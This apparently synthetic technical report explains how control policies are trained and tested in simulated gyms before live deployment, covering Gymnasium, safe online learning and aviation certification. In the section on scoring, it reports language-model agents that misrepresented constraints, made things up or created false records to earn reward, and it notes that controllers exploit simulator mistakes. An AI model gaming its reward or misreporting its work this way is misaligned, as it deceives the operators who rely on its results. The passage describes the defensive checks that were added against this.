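# Training and testing controllers in a simulated gym before live deployment

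## Controllers, closed loops and training gyms

A controller is a program or device that repeatedly reads the state of a system and chooses the next action. Thermostats and cruise control are familiar examples. Others steer robots, set the cooling of large buildings or supervise software agents built on language models. Engineers call the system under control the plant. An engineer can write the rule for choosing actions by hand, or an algorithm can learn it through reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning. The algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical score for each, and shifts towards the actions that score well.

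A controller's errors on a live plant have real consequences. The alternative is to build a simulated plant, called a gym, and train and test the controller there before releasing it to the real plant. How well this works depends on how closely the gym behaves like the real plant, and most of the method's difficulties come from differences between the two.

Control engineers say "controller" where machine-learning researchers say "policy". *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as synonyms for a map from the current state, or sensor measurements of it, to the next input. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines a policy slightly more broadly, as the probability π(a|s) of each action a in state s, so the choice of action may be partly random. Some randomness is useful during training because a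 controller that always takes the same action in a given state produces no data on the alternatives.

### A server hall under control

A server hall makes a plant small enough to work out by hand. Every five minutes its temperature T, in degrees Celsius, changes according to

T(next) = T + 0.2 (h − k u)

Here h is the heat load from the machines, which stays at 6, and u is the cooling command, which the controller can set from 0 to 12. The cooling efficiency, k, is the share of the command that turns into cooling, and its nominal value is 1. The operator wants a temperature of 25 °C and must keep it below a limit of 27 °C. When k is 1, a command of 6 exactly cancels the heat, so the temperature stays constant.

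Suppose a clogged filter has cut k to 0.8 and nobody has noticed. A controller that always commands 6 now removes 4.8 units of heat instead of 6, so the hall warms by 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24 °C at every step. A second controller adds the measured error to the same command: u = 6 + (T − 25). The hall starts at 25 °C in both cases.

| Step | Minutes | Fixed command: T | Feedback rule: T | Feedback rule: next command |
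|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 15 | 25.72 | 25.61 | 6.61 |
| 6 | 30 | 26.44 | 25.97 | 6.97 |
| 8 | 40 | 26.92 | 26.13 | 7.13 |
| 9 | 45 | 27.16 | 26.19 | 7.19 |
| 12 | 60 | 27.88 | 26.31 | 7.31 |
| 24 | 120 | 30.76 | 26.48 | 7.48 |

Under the fixed command, the temperature crosses the limit at the ninth step and keeps rising. Under the feedback rule, it settles at 26.5 °C, where the command has risen to 7.5 and 0.8 × 7.5 again equals the heat load. The feedback rule needs only the thermometer reading and no information about the filter.

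FBSwiki's *Introduction*, from the companion site to a control textbook, defines a closed loop as systems that influence one another in a cycle, and an open loop as one in which that cycle is broken. The fixed command is open-loop control because the temperature has no influence on it. The feedback rule forms a closed loop because each command changes the next temperature, which changes the next command.

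The hall example shows the limits of feedback. The rule leaves a permanent error of 1.5 °C because it adds cooling only while the hall is too warm. According to FBSwiki, removing such an error takes a further term that accumulates past errors, because a correction proportional to the current error is not enough by itself. If k fell below 0.75, the hall would settle above 27 °C and break the limit, though later than under the fixed command. Below 0.5, even full cooling could not keep up with the heat, so no controller would help. A stronger correction shrinks the remaining error, and multiplying T − 25 by 4 brings it down to about 0.4 °C. But if the multiplier is 11, with k back at 1, each correction overshoots by more than the error it responds to. The command then jumps between zero and full power every five minutes while the temperature swings by 1.2 °C.

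A controller with a memory could do better than any of these. If it has the heat load and the equation, it can calculate k from a single step. A command of 6 and a rise of 0.24 °C imply that k is 0.8, so a command of 7.5 will then hold the temperature. Researchers therefore distinguish the state, which is everything about the plant that affects its future, from the observation, which is the part that the sensors report. The hall's state includes k, but its thermometer shows only T. For cases like this, Levine and colleagues' definition allows a policy to depend on the whole history of observations.

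The loop also affects what any record of the plant contains. Levine and colleagues write the probability of a whole run as a product in which controller and plant take turns:

p(run) = d(s₀) · π(a₀|s₀) · P(s₁|s₀, a₀) · π(a₁|s₁) · P(s₂|s₁, a₁) · …

where d gives the probability of each starting state and P the probability of each next state. Replace π and the probabilities of all later states shift, although the plant has not changed. In the hall the two controllers agree for one step, since both command 6 at 25 °C, and from then on they meet different temperatures. An open-loop test, which scores a controller on recorded situations, leaves this out: whatever the controller proposes at one recorded moment, the next recorded temperature stays the same.

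### Reward, value and safety cost

An episode is one run of the plant from a starting state to an end. The trainer records it as a sequence of observations, actions, rewards and costs. The reward is the score for a single step. For the hall, it could be minus the distance from the target after the step, −|T − 25|, so a perfect score is zero.

A good immediate reward can lead somewhere bad, so learning algorithms aim at the sum of rewards over time. Usually they discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The value of a state s under a policy π is the expected discounted return from there:

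V(s) = E[ r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + γ³ r₃ + … ], starting from s and choosing every action with π

E is the average over all randomness in the policy and the plant. When γ is 0.9, a reward twelve steps ahead (one hour in the hall) counts 28% as much as an immediate one. If k is 0.8, the hall starts at 25 °C and the run never ends, the fixed command has a value of −24 and the feedback rule has a value of about −9.8.

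Most learning methods use the sum's recursive form, in which the value of a state equals the expected reward of the next step plus γ times the value of the state that follows. A related function, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. With an accurate Q, an algorithm can improve a policy by choosing the action with the highest Q in each state.

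Safety cost is a separate tally of how often, or how badly, the plant breaks a limit. In the hall it could be 1 for every step that ends above 27 °C and 0 otherwise. Over the first hour with k at 0.8, the fixed command has a safety cost of 4 and the feedback rule has a cost of 0. Schoellig and colleagues make the same separation in their general statement of the control problem, which has an objective J to minimise and constraints of the form g(x, u) ≤ 0 on states and inputs. For the hall, the constraint is T − 27 ≤ 0.

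A single number would be simpler, but it allows trade-offs that an operator may not want. Under the reward above, one step at 28 °C loses 3 points, while three steps at 26.5 °C lose 4.5. An algorithm that only maximizes the reward would therefore choose the brief violation over fifteen minutes of harmless warmth. A large penalty for crossing the limit would reverse that choice, but someone would have to set its size, which would determine when breaking the limit is still worthwhile.

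### The gym and its interface

A gym is a simulated plant with a standard set of commands. The most important are *reset*, which puts the plant in a starting state and returns the first observation, and *step*, which applies one action and returns what follows. A full episode takes a few lines:

```
obs = gym.reset()                      # new starting state, first reading
over = false
while not over:
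    action = controller(obs)           # choose a cooling command
    next_obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = gym.step(action)
    record(obs, action, reward, info.cost, next_obs)
    obs = next_obs
    over = terminated or truncated
```

For the hall, *step* contains little more than the temperature equation, the reward and the check against 27 °C. It returns the five results that the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide lists for Gymnasium, the most widely known current version of the interface. None of them is a safety cost, but a designer can pass one through *info*, a slot for additional data.

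The starting state set by *reset* can determine whether a gym shows any difference between two controllers. With k at 1 and every episode starting at 25 °C, the fixed command and the feedback rule both have a value of exactly zero, and running more episodes will not separate them. If episodes start at 26 °C instead, the fixed command leaves the hall at 26 °C permanently and has a value of −10, against about −2.9 for the feedback rule.

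*OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016) describes the toolkit that the name and the interface come from. Researchers already had shared software for such experiments, including RL-Glue from 2009 and a collection of Atari games from 2013. OpenAI first built Gym to speed up its own research, then released it with a growing set of test problems behind one common interface. Brockman and colleagues chose to standardise the environment but not the agent. The program choosing the actions can therefore update itself after every step, after every thousand episodes or not at all, and the same loop can be used to train a controller or to test one whose learning is off.

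OpenAI put few resources into Gym after releasing it, and by late 2020 nobody was maintaining it. In early 2021 the company handed control to outside developers, who later formed a nonprofit, the Farama Foundation. In October 2022 the foundation announced Gymnasium, a continuation of the same code under a new name (Farama Foundation, 2022). By then, users had installed Gym more than 43 million times.

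Gymnasium also changed how the interface reports the end of an episode, which affects what a controller learns. The 2016 version used a single flag, *done*. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium* why the newer version has two. Termination means the plant has reached a state that ends the task, such as a crash or a finished job. No reward can follow, so the value after that state is zero. Truncation means time ran out while the plant could have continued, so the algorithm should add its estimate of the last state's value. Their example is a car race over a set number of laps. If the finish line terminates the episode, the car loses nothing by driving in a way that would make it crash just beyond the line. If the finish line truncates the episode, the car learns to drive as though the race continued, which is slower and safer.

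A server hall keeps running after midnight, so a gym with day-long episodes should truncate them. If the reward penalizes electricity use and the designer mistakenly marks midnight as termination, the best policy may be to cut the cooling shortly before midnight, because the warm hall's effect on later rewards is ignored.

The design also includes version numbers. Brockman and colleagues promised a new number for every change to an environment, because results from before and after a change are not comparable. The Farama Foundation still follows this practice. Its *Gymnasium Release Notes* for April 2026 record a new version of Taxi, a small built-in test problem, because the rain in it had not behaved as documented. Controllers trained on the rainy setting in the earlier version had therefore been trained under incorrect conditions.

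### Four ways of learning and two meanings of "offline"

The loop in the pseudocode would work on either a real hall or a simulated one. An algorithm can use the resulting records immediately, later or repeatedly. Researchers distinguish four arrangements.

Learning on the live plant is the most direct method. The current controller runs the hall, the algorithm adjusts it using the latest readings, and the adjusted controller takes over. This means every poor intermediate version controls real servers for some time.

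Learning in a simulator follows the same cycle, with the gym in place of the hall. Poor versions of the controller cannot overheat the real hall, and the trainer can run many copies of the gym at once. However, the controller adapts to the simulator's k, and if that is 1 while the hall's is 0.8, training will not reveal the difference.

Learning from a growing log means storing every step in a replay buffer and training on the whole buffer. Levine and colleagues describe the buffer as holding the experience of every version of the controller so far, with each new version adding more. This makes better use of the data, but half-trained controllers still have to act, in the hall or in a gym.

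An algorithm that learns from a fixed dataset cannot try out actions itself. Some behaviour policy, perhaps a human operator or an older controller, chose the actions in the past, and the algorithm has only the record. Levine and colleagues warn that many methods that do well with a growing dataset often fail on a fixed one.

They also see the popularity of simulators in robotics and autonomous driving as a symptom of this weakness. They argue that if algorithms could learn from stored data, engineers often wouldn't need to design detailed simulators by hand, and that fields such as computer vision, where learning from data works well, use simulators much less. The argument is reasonable, but the hall example suggests a limit. If the operator always commanded 6, the log contains no example of what a command of 10 does. An algorithm can fill that gap only by assuming something, such as that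 cooling rises in proportion to the command. A simulator is a detailed set of such assumptions, which may be wrong but are written down where someone can check them.

The word "offline" has two senses in this literature. Levine and colleagues use it to mean learning from a fixed dataset with no further interaction, and they treat training in simulation as a different approach. Schoellig and colleagues call learning offline when the data-gathering and learning phase is typically separate from the controller's operation, which can include training in a simulator. The same paper also uses the first sense when its overview of methods lists "offline RL from a fixed dataset" as an alternative to interaction with a simulator.

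In this report, *offline training* means any training away from the live plant, whether in a gym or from records. *Offline reinforcement learning* is narrower and means learning only from a fixed dataset. *Online learning* means changing the controller while it operates the live plant. Training with an algorithm that textbooks call online, because it learns from its own fresh experience, still counts as offline if all that experience comes from a gym. Saying that a controller "learned offline" therefore doesn't specify whether it tried actions and observed the results or learned only from records of actions chosen by others.

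## Deciding whether a controller may learn on the live system

Once a controller moves from the gym to the real plant, its operator has to decide whether it may keep learning. The four main options differ in what can change while the controller is running.

| Option | What changes in service | What happens in the server hall as a filter clogs |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted online learning | The controller, at any step and in any direction | It adapts, but sometimes overheats the hall while trying out commands |
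| Online learning inside proven limits | The controller, within a range that engineers have shown to be safe | It adapts as far as the proof allows |
| Periodic retraining | Nothing between releases, while engineers train and test the next version elsewhere | It falls behind until the next release |
| No retraining | Nothing | It copes only with the clogging that its fixed rule can handle |

A frozen controller still reacts to the plant, but unlike a controller that learns online, it doesn't change its formula. For example, the command from the hall's feedback rule rises as the hall warms, but the formula 6 + (T − 25) stays the same. A frozen controller with a memory can even estimate the cooling efficiency, k, from recent readings and use the estimate at the next step.

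The case against live learning is that learning requires trying actions whose effects are still unknown, some of the resulting harm is permanent, changing the controller invalidates its earlier test results, and live feedback can be wrong.

### The cost of exploration

Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that as long as the plant's behaviour is uncertain, every action is partly an experiment that could end in catastrophic failure.

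We can use the server hall to estimate how much learning on the live system worsens control. Suppose the hall's controller has five commands, 0, 3, 6, 9 and 12. It picks one at random on 5% of steps and otherwise takes the command it currently rates best. Suppose also that it has already learned to hold the hall at 25 °C and correct any disturbance at once.

With a heat load of 6, an "off" command (0) warms the hall by 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 °C. If the hall starts at 25 °C, one "off" command takes it to 26.2 °C, and a command of 12 at the next step brings it back to 25 °C. Two "off" commands in a row take it to 27.4 °C, above the 27 °C limit.

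- Chance of a random "off" at any step: 0.05 × 1/5 = 0.01
- Chance of two in a row: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- Expected crossings per day, at 288 steps a day: 0.0288, or one in about 35 days

An operator with a hundred such halls would see almost three crossings a day. Halving the share of random actions would cut the crossings to a quarter, because each crossing takes two unlucky commands. But the controller would try each unfamiliar command half as often, so it would learn more slowly.

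These figures are for a good controller in a hall with a clean filter. Suppose the filter has clogged, k has fallen to 0.8, and the controller follows the feedback rule, rounded to the nearest of the five commands. The hall then hovers between 26.4 and 26.7 °C, where a single command of 0 or 3 is enough to push it over the limit. The same 5% of random actions now causes five or six crossings a day. So exploration can be most dangerous when the plant has changed and the controller has the most to learn.

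Not all learning needs random actions, though. A controller that knows the hall's equation can calculate k from one step under its ordinary command. Similarly, when Vignola and colleagues trained a controller to swing up a simulated pendulum, requiring it to explore made little difference in the first episode because the actions that looked best were already informative. But ordinary operation reveals only the effects of ordinary commands. The claim about exploration is therefore right about learning new behaviour, but too strong for updating one number in a known equation.

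### Lasting harm, outdated tests and false readings

A live plant has no equivalent of the gym's *reset* command, which undoes any damage, and how much this matters depends on the plant. At 27.4 °C the hall needs one step of full cooling to get back under its limit, and a sensible operator will have set that limit below the temperature at which machines fail. The operator could reasonably weigh one five-minute breach of the limit every 35 days against the electricity that a better controller saves. There is no comparable trade-off for a drone that hits the ground. Even where a crash does no damage, someone has to put the machine back at its starting point, which Vignola and colleagues call a practical obstacle to their own method.

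The claim about test results rests partly on statistics. If a frozen controller runs for n days without a crossing, and crossings occur independently at a constant rate, the operator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n per day. Showing that the rate is below one a year therefore takes about 1,095 clean days. A gym can simulate that many days quickly, but if a controller rewrites itself every night, the count of clean days restarts each morning and never exceeds one, which is enough to rule out only rates above about three a day.

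Test results depend on the plant as well as the controller, so they can stop applying even if the controller is frozen. A thousand days without problems at k = 1 are weak evidence about a hall where k = 0.7. Some evidence also remains valid when the controller changes. If engineers have shown that every controller within some range is safe, the learner can update the controller within that range without invalidating that result.

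Faulty feedback harms frozen controllers too, but the damage lasts longer in a learner. Suppose the reward penalises electricity use and the thermometer sticks at the target of 25 °C. Every command appears to hold the target temperature, so "off" earns the highest reward because it uses the least electricity. A live learner gradually shifts towards "off" while the hall overheats. The frozen feedback rule receives the same false reading and keeps commanding 6, which is right if k is 1 but too little if the filter is clogged. After a technician replaces the thermometer, the frozen rule works as before, whereas the learner keeps favouring "off" until further learning corrects it.

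Periodic retraining on the hall's log would include the same false readings, but engineers would have time to find the bad day, delete it and test the new version before release. This is an argument for waiting before acting on live data, not against using it.

### What a frozen controller misses

The main argument for live learning is that plants change. Suppose the hall's filter clogs steadily, so that k falls by 0.01 a day from 1. The frozen feedback rule keeps the hall under 27 °C until k reaches 0.75, on day 25. If the first new version arrives on day 30, the hall will be above the limit for five days. Weekly releases, each recalibrated to the current k, would keep the hall under 27 °C until about day 50, because k would fall by only 0.07 between versions. After that, k would be below 0.5 and no controller could help.

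A frozen controller with a memory would last just as long without a new release, but its designer has to know in advance that k can vary. If someone installs a row of machines that blocks the airflow to the thermometer, an estimate of k will not describe the problem.

The other argument is that no simulator fully reproduces the real system. Vignola and colleagues write that reinforcement learning is largely confined to plants that engineers can simulate accurately or for which they have good demonstrations, because live training is dangerous and needs a lot of data. Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016) point out in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* that engineers usually use a model to calculate which states a controller can recover from. Since the model is only approximate, the result can include states from which the real system would fail.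 Experiments on the real system can correct such mistakes, so refusing all live data also carries safety risks.

Both arguments show that live data is valuable, but not that the controller has to change while in service. Engineers can collect the data, correct the gym and release a new version. Online learning updates the controller sooner, so the choice depends largely on whether the plant changes faster than engineers can retrain, test and release.

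### Learning inside proven limits

A simple rule that allows a command only if the next temperature is sure to stay at or below 27 °C would prevent the crossings in the hall. "Off" adds 1.2 °C, so the controller may use it only up to 25.8 °C. It can still try every command, but not at every temperature. The rule relies on the heat load never exceeding 6 and k never falling below 0.5, neither of which the controller learned by itself. If new machines raise the load to 10, "off" adds 2 °C, and using it at 25.8 °C, as the rule permits, takes the hall to 27.8 °C.

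Published methods for safe online learning use prior knowledge to determine where the controller may go at first, then use new data to enlarge that area.

Berkenkamp and colleagues work with the region of attraction, the set of states from which a given controller brings the plant back to its target. To show that a state is in this region, they use a Lyapunov function, a measure of distance from the target that must shrink as the plant runs. For the hall, the squared error V = (T − 25)² works. If V shrinks everywhere in a band around the target, a run that starts inside the band cannot leave it. When k is 1, the feedback rule turns an error e into 0.8e, so V falls by 36% per step. When the correction is multiplied by 11, e becomes −1.2e and V grows by 44% per step, so this proof of safety fails, as it should.

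On a real plant, nobody knows exactly how fast V shrinks. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore model the unknown part of the plant with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches a margin of error to every prediction. The margin is narrow near existing measurements and wide elsewhere. A state counts as safe only if, given these margins, V shrinks there with high probability. The algorithm then takes measurements inside the safe region, which narrows the margins and expands the region.

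The 2016 method maps the safe region of a given controller. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) extended the method to also improve the controller, and later work on safe online learning often builds on this paper. In the paper's main experiment, the algorithm trained a neural network to balance a pendulum upright without ever letting it fall. Both methods were tested only in simulation.

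#### Sampling possible plants

Checking a controller against every plant that fits the data usually takes too much computation, so Vignola and colleagues check it against a finite number of samples. Suppose the hall is at 26.3 °C, k is between 0.7 and 1, and the controller's candidate command is 3.

| Sampled k | Next temperature |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 26.90 °C |
| 0.85 | 26.99 °C |
| 0.70 | 27.08 °C |

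A planner that relied on the average k of 0.85 would allow the command, but one that required every sample to stay below the limit would reject it. The second planner would allow the command if later readings showed that k was at least 0.9, because the worst case would then be 26.96 °C.

Before each episode, the algorithm of Vignola and colleagues looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

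maximise reward(π, average model)
subject to cost(π, model m) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model m
and uncertainty(π) ≥ a set threshold

d is the limit on an episode's expected safety cost, and Δ is a margin for the difference between the real plant and the closest sample. The last line makes the controller visit situations that the model predicts poorly, and it has no effect when the most rewarding policy already visits them. Learning stops when the model's predictions are not uncertain enough under any safe policy to meet the threshold.

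Vignola and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the policy stays within the budget in every episode. The proof assumes a known limit B on how far the initial model can be from the real plant, and at least one starting policy that is safe, with some margin, for every plant within that limit. The initial model can come from a simulator, in which case B limits the reality gap. This kind of online learning does not replace offline training, because it needs a gym or a dataset to start from and a trustworthy limit on how wrong that starting point may be.

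The required number of samples, M, grows quickly with that figure:

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−D (B²/2 + φ)))

where δ is the accepted chance that no sample is close to the real plant, D is the number of state variables, and φ rises as the samples have to come closer. Take δ = 0.05, D = 1 and φ = 3 as an illustration. If B is 1, the formula requires 98 samples. If B is 3, it requires about 5,400. Keeping B at 1 but adding a second state variable raises the number to about 3,300. Vignola and colleagues observe that far fewer samples produce safe policies in practice, but their proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

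The method was tested on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. Over five repetitions with different random numbers, it stayed within the safety limit throughout training and came close to the best possible performance. A version that checked only the average model broke the limit in both tasks.

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. The car ran at 60 control steps per second. Because its motors and the tracking system both had delays, each observation combined the last five measurements into 45 numbers. The safety cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions with the tyres. Vignola and colleagues first trained a policy offline on recordings of real driving, then let it learn on the car. Over three repetitions, the reward rose above that of the starting policy and the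 car stayed within its safety limit. A version that relied on average cost estimates had higher safety costs during training.

This is good evidence that safe online learning can work on a fast physical machine, but it does not confirm the theory, because the proof applies to Gaussian processes and the car used a group of neural networks, estimating uncertainty from how much they disagreed. The budget also limits only the expected cost over a whole episode, so it allows an occasional serious violation if most episodes have little or no violation. Finally, the algorithm can reach a policy only through a continuous path of safe policies from its starting point, so it cannot reach a better controller if every path to it crosses an unsafe range.

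#### Choosing among certified controllers

In *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) restrict the learner to a table of feedback rules. Engineers prepare the table in advance and show that each rule keeps the plant inside a safe set once it starts there, a property called forward invariance. The learner only chooses which rule to apply next and never sets a motor command directly, so even a random choice should be safe. A safety filter, by contrast, lets the controller propose any command and corrects unsafe ones at run time.

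Tsai and colleagues applied the idea to a simulated quadcopter that had to fly to a point and hover there. After training, they compared the learned policy with more random ones over 40 runs each. Every run lasted ten seconds, or 1,000 time steps.

| Policy | Average total reward | Average switches between rules | Largest pitch angle (radians) | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | −1,873 | 27 | 0.314 | 0 of 40 |
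| 10% random | −1,914 | 206 | 0.314 | 0 of 40 |
| 30% random | −2,143 | 515 | 0.320 | 0 of 40 |
| Fully random | −2,353 | 987 | 0.328 | 0 of 40 |

Randomness made the flying less efficient but hardly changed the largest tilt, which stayed at about 18 or 19 degrees. This is what Tsai and colleagues wanted, since the table is meant to provide safety while learning improves performance. However, forty runs without a failure can't by themselves rule out a failure rate of about 7% per run. There was no hardware test.

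The proof also doesn't cover switching between rules, which the learner does. It shows that each rule is safe if the controller keeps using it, but two rules that are stable separately can be unstable when alternated. Suppose a plant's state consists of two numbers, (x, y). Rule A changes it to (2y, 0) and rule B changes it to (0, 2x). Applying either rule twice brings any state to (0, 0). But if the state starts at (1, 0) and the rules alternate, beginning with B, it goes to (0, 2), (4, 0), (0, 8) and so on, growing without limit. A complete proof would need one Lyapunov function that shrinks under every rule, or a minimum time between switches. Tsai and colleagues impose a minimum time, but their proof does not use it. The fully random runs suggest that switching does no harm in this simulation.

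On this evidence, online learning within proven limits suits a plant that changes faster than engineers can issue new versions of the controller, if they can specify a safe starting controller and a believable limit on their model's error. Few plants meet all three conditions. Periodic retraining is the better default for the rest, although leaving the controller fixed makes sense where the plant barely changes or where the burden of approving a new version outweighs the benefit. Unrestricted online learning is defensible only where mistakes do little harm and can be reversed.

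### Where aviation draws the line

Aviation has chosen periodic retraining, at least for now. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee on artificial intelligence in 2019. Its statement of concerns, EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), is still current and covers only models that stop learning before they enter service. The aircraft or ground system may collect data for later use, but any further training takes place in a separate environment, and the retrained model returns to service as a new version. The committee postponed the subject of online learning until after the publication of the standard it was preparing.

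That standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is narrower still. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US Federal Aviation Administration, the first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known correct answers. The model may not adapt in service. The standard also excludes aviation's two most critical assurance levels, A and B, which apply to functions whose failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

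The committee lists excluding online learning as one way to limit risk. It treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model that updates itself after approval fits neither description. This shows that certifiers lack a way to approve such a model, but not that online learning is always unsafe.

As of December 2026, the standard is still a draft. A first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments, and the committee's June 2026 target has passed. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target date of 31 December 2026.

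The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set similar limits in the March 2024 issue of its concept paper, its preliminary guidance for companies that seek approval. That issue covers models that are "frozen" at the time of approval, excludes online learning, and leaves reinforcement learning to a later update. In June, EASA (2026) published that update as a proposed third issue, which includes reinforcement learning, and accepted comments until 12 August. In a paper for a September conference, EASA still described it as a proposal.

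Formal rules are further behind. EASA's proposed specifications of November 2025 cover supervised and unsupervised learning, and reinforcement learning is to follow, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Their exclusions include online-learning systems, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone-regulation blog 120magl.

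Aviation restricts online learning and reinforcement learning separately. A controller that learned by trial and error in simulation and was frozen before entering service would meet the requirement not to learn in operation. It would still fall outside the first issue of ED-324, because it learned from rewards instead of correct answers. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to cover reinforcement learning in a second issue. By 30 June 2027, EUROCAE aims to publish an analysis of what the standard lacks for this purpose.

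## Building the simulated environment

If a controller stops learning at release, all its trial-and-error learning happens in the gym. Any condition missing from the gym will be new to the controller when it occurs in service.

### Operating conditions

The designer starts with a list of conditions that the controller must handle. For the server hall, it could be:

- a heat load between 3 and 8
- a cooling efficiency, k, between 0.7 and 1
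- a starting temperature between 22 and 27 °C
- a thermometer that sticks, a reading that goes missing or a fan that stops

The ranges have to be compatible. With a load of 8 and k at 0.7, full cooling removes 8.4 units of heat, so a good controller can prevent overheating. At k = 0.6 it removes only 7.2, and the hall overheats whatever the controller does. Such episodes can test an alarm, but a learning algorithm can learn little from them.

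Logs of normal operation show which conditions occur, but usually contain few difficult ones. *X-World 1.6* (GWM Team, XPeng, 2026) describes a driving simulator that learns from real recordings and generates camera video. Lane keeping and steady cruising dominate those recordings, so the developers selected extra clips of rarer manoeuvres. They used the car's motion to find some, such as long sharp curves and full stops, and event labels to find others, such as merging and overtaking.

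When the gym oversamples rare conditions, a controller's average failure rate across simulated days no longer estimates its rate in live use. Suppose the hall's thermometer sticks on one real day in 1,000 but on one simulated day in ten. A controller that overheats the hall on half of the days with a stuck thermometer and on 0.1% of other days fails on 5.1% of simulated days. If the results are weighted by how often the fault really occurs, the failure rate is 0.15%. The gym should therefore record which condition it drew for each episode, so that a tester can calculate both rates.

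### Observations and actions

The observation should contain only what the live controller will receive, with the same noise and delay. Suppose readings in the real hall arrive five minutes late, but the gym has no delay. With k at 1 and a heat load of 6, the best rule in the gym is u = 6 + 5(T − 25), which removes any error up to 1.2 °C in one step. In the real hall, the rule responds to the temperature from one step earlier, so a hall that starts at a steady 26 °C swings between 24 and 26 °C every half hour and never settles. Training with the delay would favour a gentler rule. Replacing the multiplier of 5 with 1.25 gives the fastest correction that doesn't overshoot.

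A gym also contains values that no sensor measures. If the observation includes k, training can produce a controller that commands 6/k, which is useless in a hall where nothing measures k. Using hidden values to calculate the reward is safer, because a frozen controller usually doesn't need a reward. However, *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulation for robot learning, warns that some controllers use the reward to plan while they run, and that the real plant may have no way of calculating it.

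Sensor noise must be modelled with the same care. Many simulators add an independent random error of fixed size to each reading, but real errors often persist over time or depend on the plant's state. Averaging 25 readings cuts independent errors to a fifth, but it doesn't correct a thermometer that reads 0.5 °C low all afternoon. If the designer can choose between sensors, the one that is easier to simulate may be better. Aljalbout and colleagues report that depth images leave a smaller gap between simulation and reality than colour images, which are hard to render realistically.

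Actions in the gym need the same limits as the real actuator. If the gym allows commands up to 12 but the real chiller stops at 7, the original feedback rule will look safe at k = 0.8, with the simulated hall settling at 26.5 °C. The real chiller can remove only 5.6 of the 6 units of heat, so the real hall will pass 27 °C and keep warming.

Lag is harder to reproduce. Most simulators model motors as responding immediately and in proportion to the command, but real motors have delays, limits on how fast their output can change, and dead zones where small commands do nothing. Commands also pass through low-level controllers whose filters manufacturers often don't disclose. Running the same control software in the gym and on the plant, at the same rate and with the same safety checks, removes some of these differences.

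### Scoring and ending an episode

The gym should report reward and safety cost as separate numbers, even if the training algorithm later combines them. An operator can then change the limit on one without redefining the other.

A reward based only on the final result can miss many errors. *Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a gym that Uber built for language-model agents, with customer support as its test case. The gym's basic reward compares the final state of a simulated database with the correct answer. When this was the only reward, agents misrepresented a constraint in about 40% of the episodes that earned it and made something up in about 3.8%. The paper gives no sample size, so these figures are only a rough guide.

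The developers added three checks. The first looks for forbidden values in the records. The second compares the current number of records with the number at the start, which exposes an agent that creates false records to earn reward. The third compares factual claims in the agent's reply with what the tools returned. All three affect the reward. Also reporting violations separately would show how often a successful agent breaks a rule.

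Confusing a time limit with a true end (truncation with termination, in Gymnasium's terms) distorts the estimated value V. Many algorithms learn V by moving it towards a target:

after a true end: target = r
after any other step, including a time limit: target = r + γ V(next state)

Suppose k is 0.8 and the hall has settled at 26.5 °C, so every step loses 1.5 points. With γ at 0.9, the correct value is −15. If the gym marks time limits as true ends, the last step's target is only −1.5. The thermometer doesn't show how much time is left, so the algorithm averages this target with those from all other steps at the same temperature. The estimate is about −14.5 with 288-step episodes, which is nearly right, but −7.9 with ten-step episodes, about half the true loss.

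The opposite error hides the consequences of failure. If overheating shuts the hall down for good but the gym reports a time limit, the algorithm adds estimated future rewards as if the hall were still running.

When every reward is negative, a controller can score best by failing early, even if the environment reports the failure correctly. From 26.5 °C, turning the cooling off takes the hall to 27.7 °C, which loses 2.7 points and ends the episode, while continuing loses 15 points. The designer can prevent this with a large penalty for shutdown or a positive reward for every step within limits.

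### Ways to model the plant

Behind the interface, the gym needs something that calculates what happens next. Designers have several options, and often combine them.

| Plant model | What it is built from | What it tends to get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physical equations | Known laws and measured values | Effects that the designer left out as minor |
| Equations fitted to logs | The same laws, with values adjusted to match recordings | Conditions where several sets of values fit the log equally well |
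| Learned model | A neural network trained on recorded steps | States and actions that are rare in the log |
| Hybrid | Equations plus a learned correction | The correction, outside the data behind it |
| Replay | A recording of a real run | Any response to a new action |
| Generated video world | A network that produces camera images in response to actions | Long runs, and places that its references don't cover |
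| Language model as user or tool | A prompt and the conversation so far | Consistent facts and realistic human reactions |

Fitting values to logs, which engineers call system identification, can give wrong values even when the logs contain no errors. If the hall always runs at a command of 6 and warms by 0.24 °C per step, a load of 6 with k at 0.8 fits the log just as well as a load of 7.2 with k at 1. But at a command of 10, the hall would cool by 0.4 °C per step with the first pair of values and by 0.56 °C with the second. Engineers can tell the two pairs apart only if the log includes different commands.

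A learned model has the same problem and is less constrained, because nothing in it requires cooling to rise with the command. It also uses each prediction as the input for the next, so small errors can grow. Training makes this worse because, as Aljalbout and colleagues note, a controller can score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. The algorithm may therefore steer towards states where the model is wrong.

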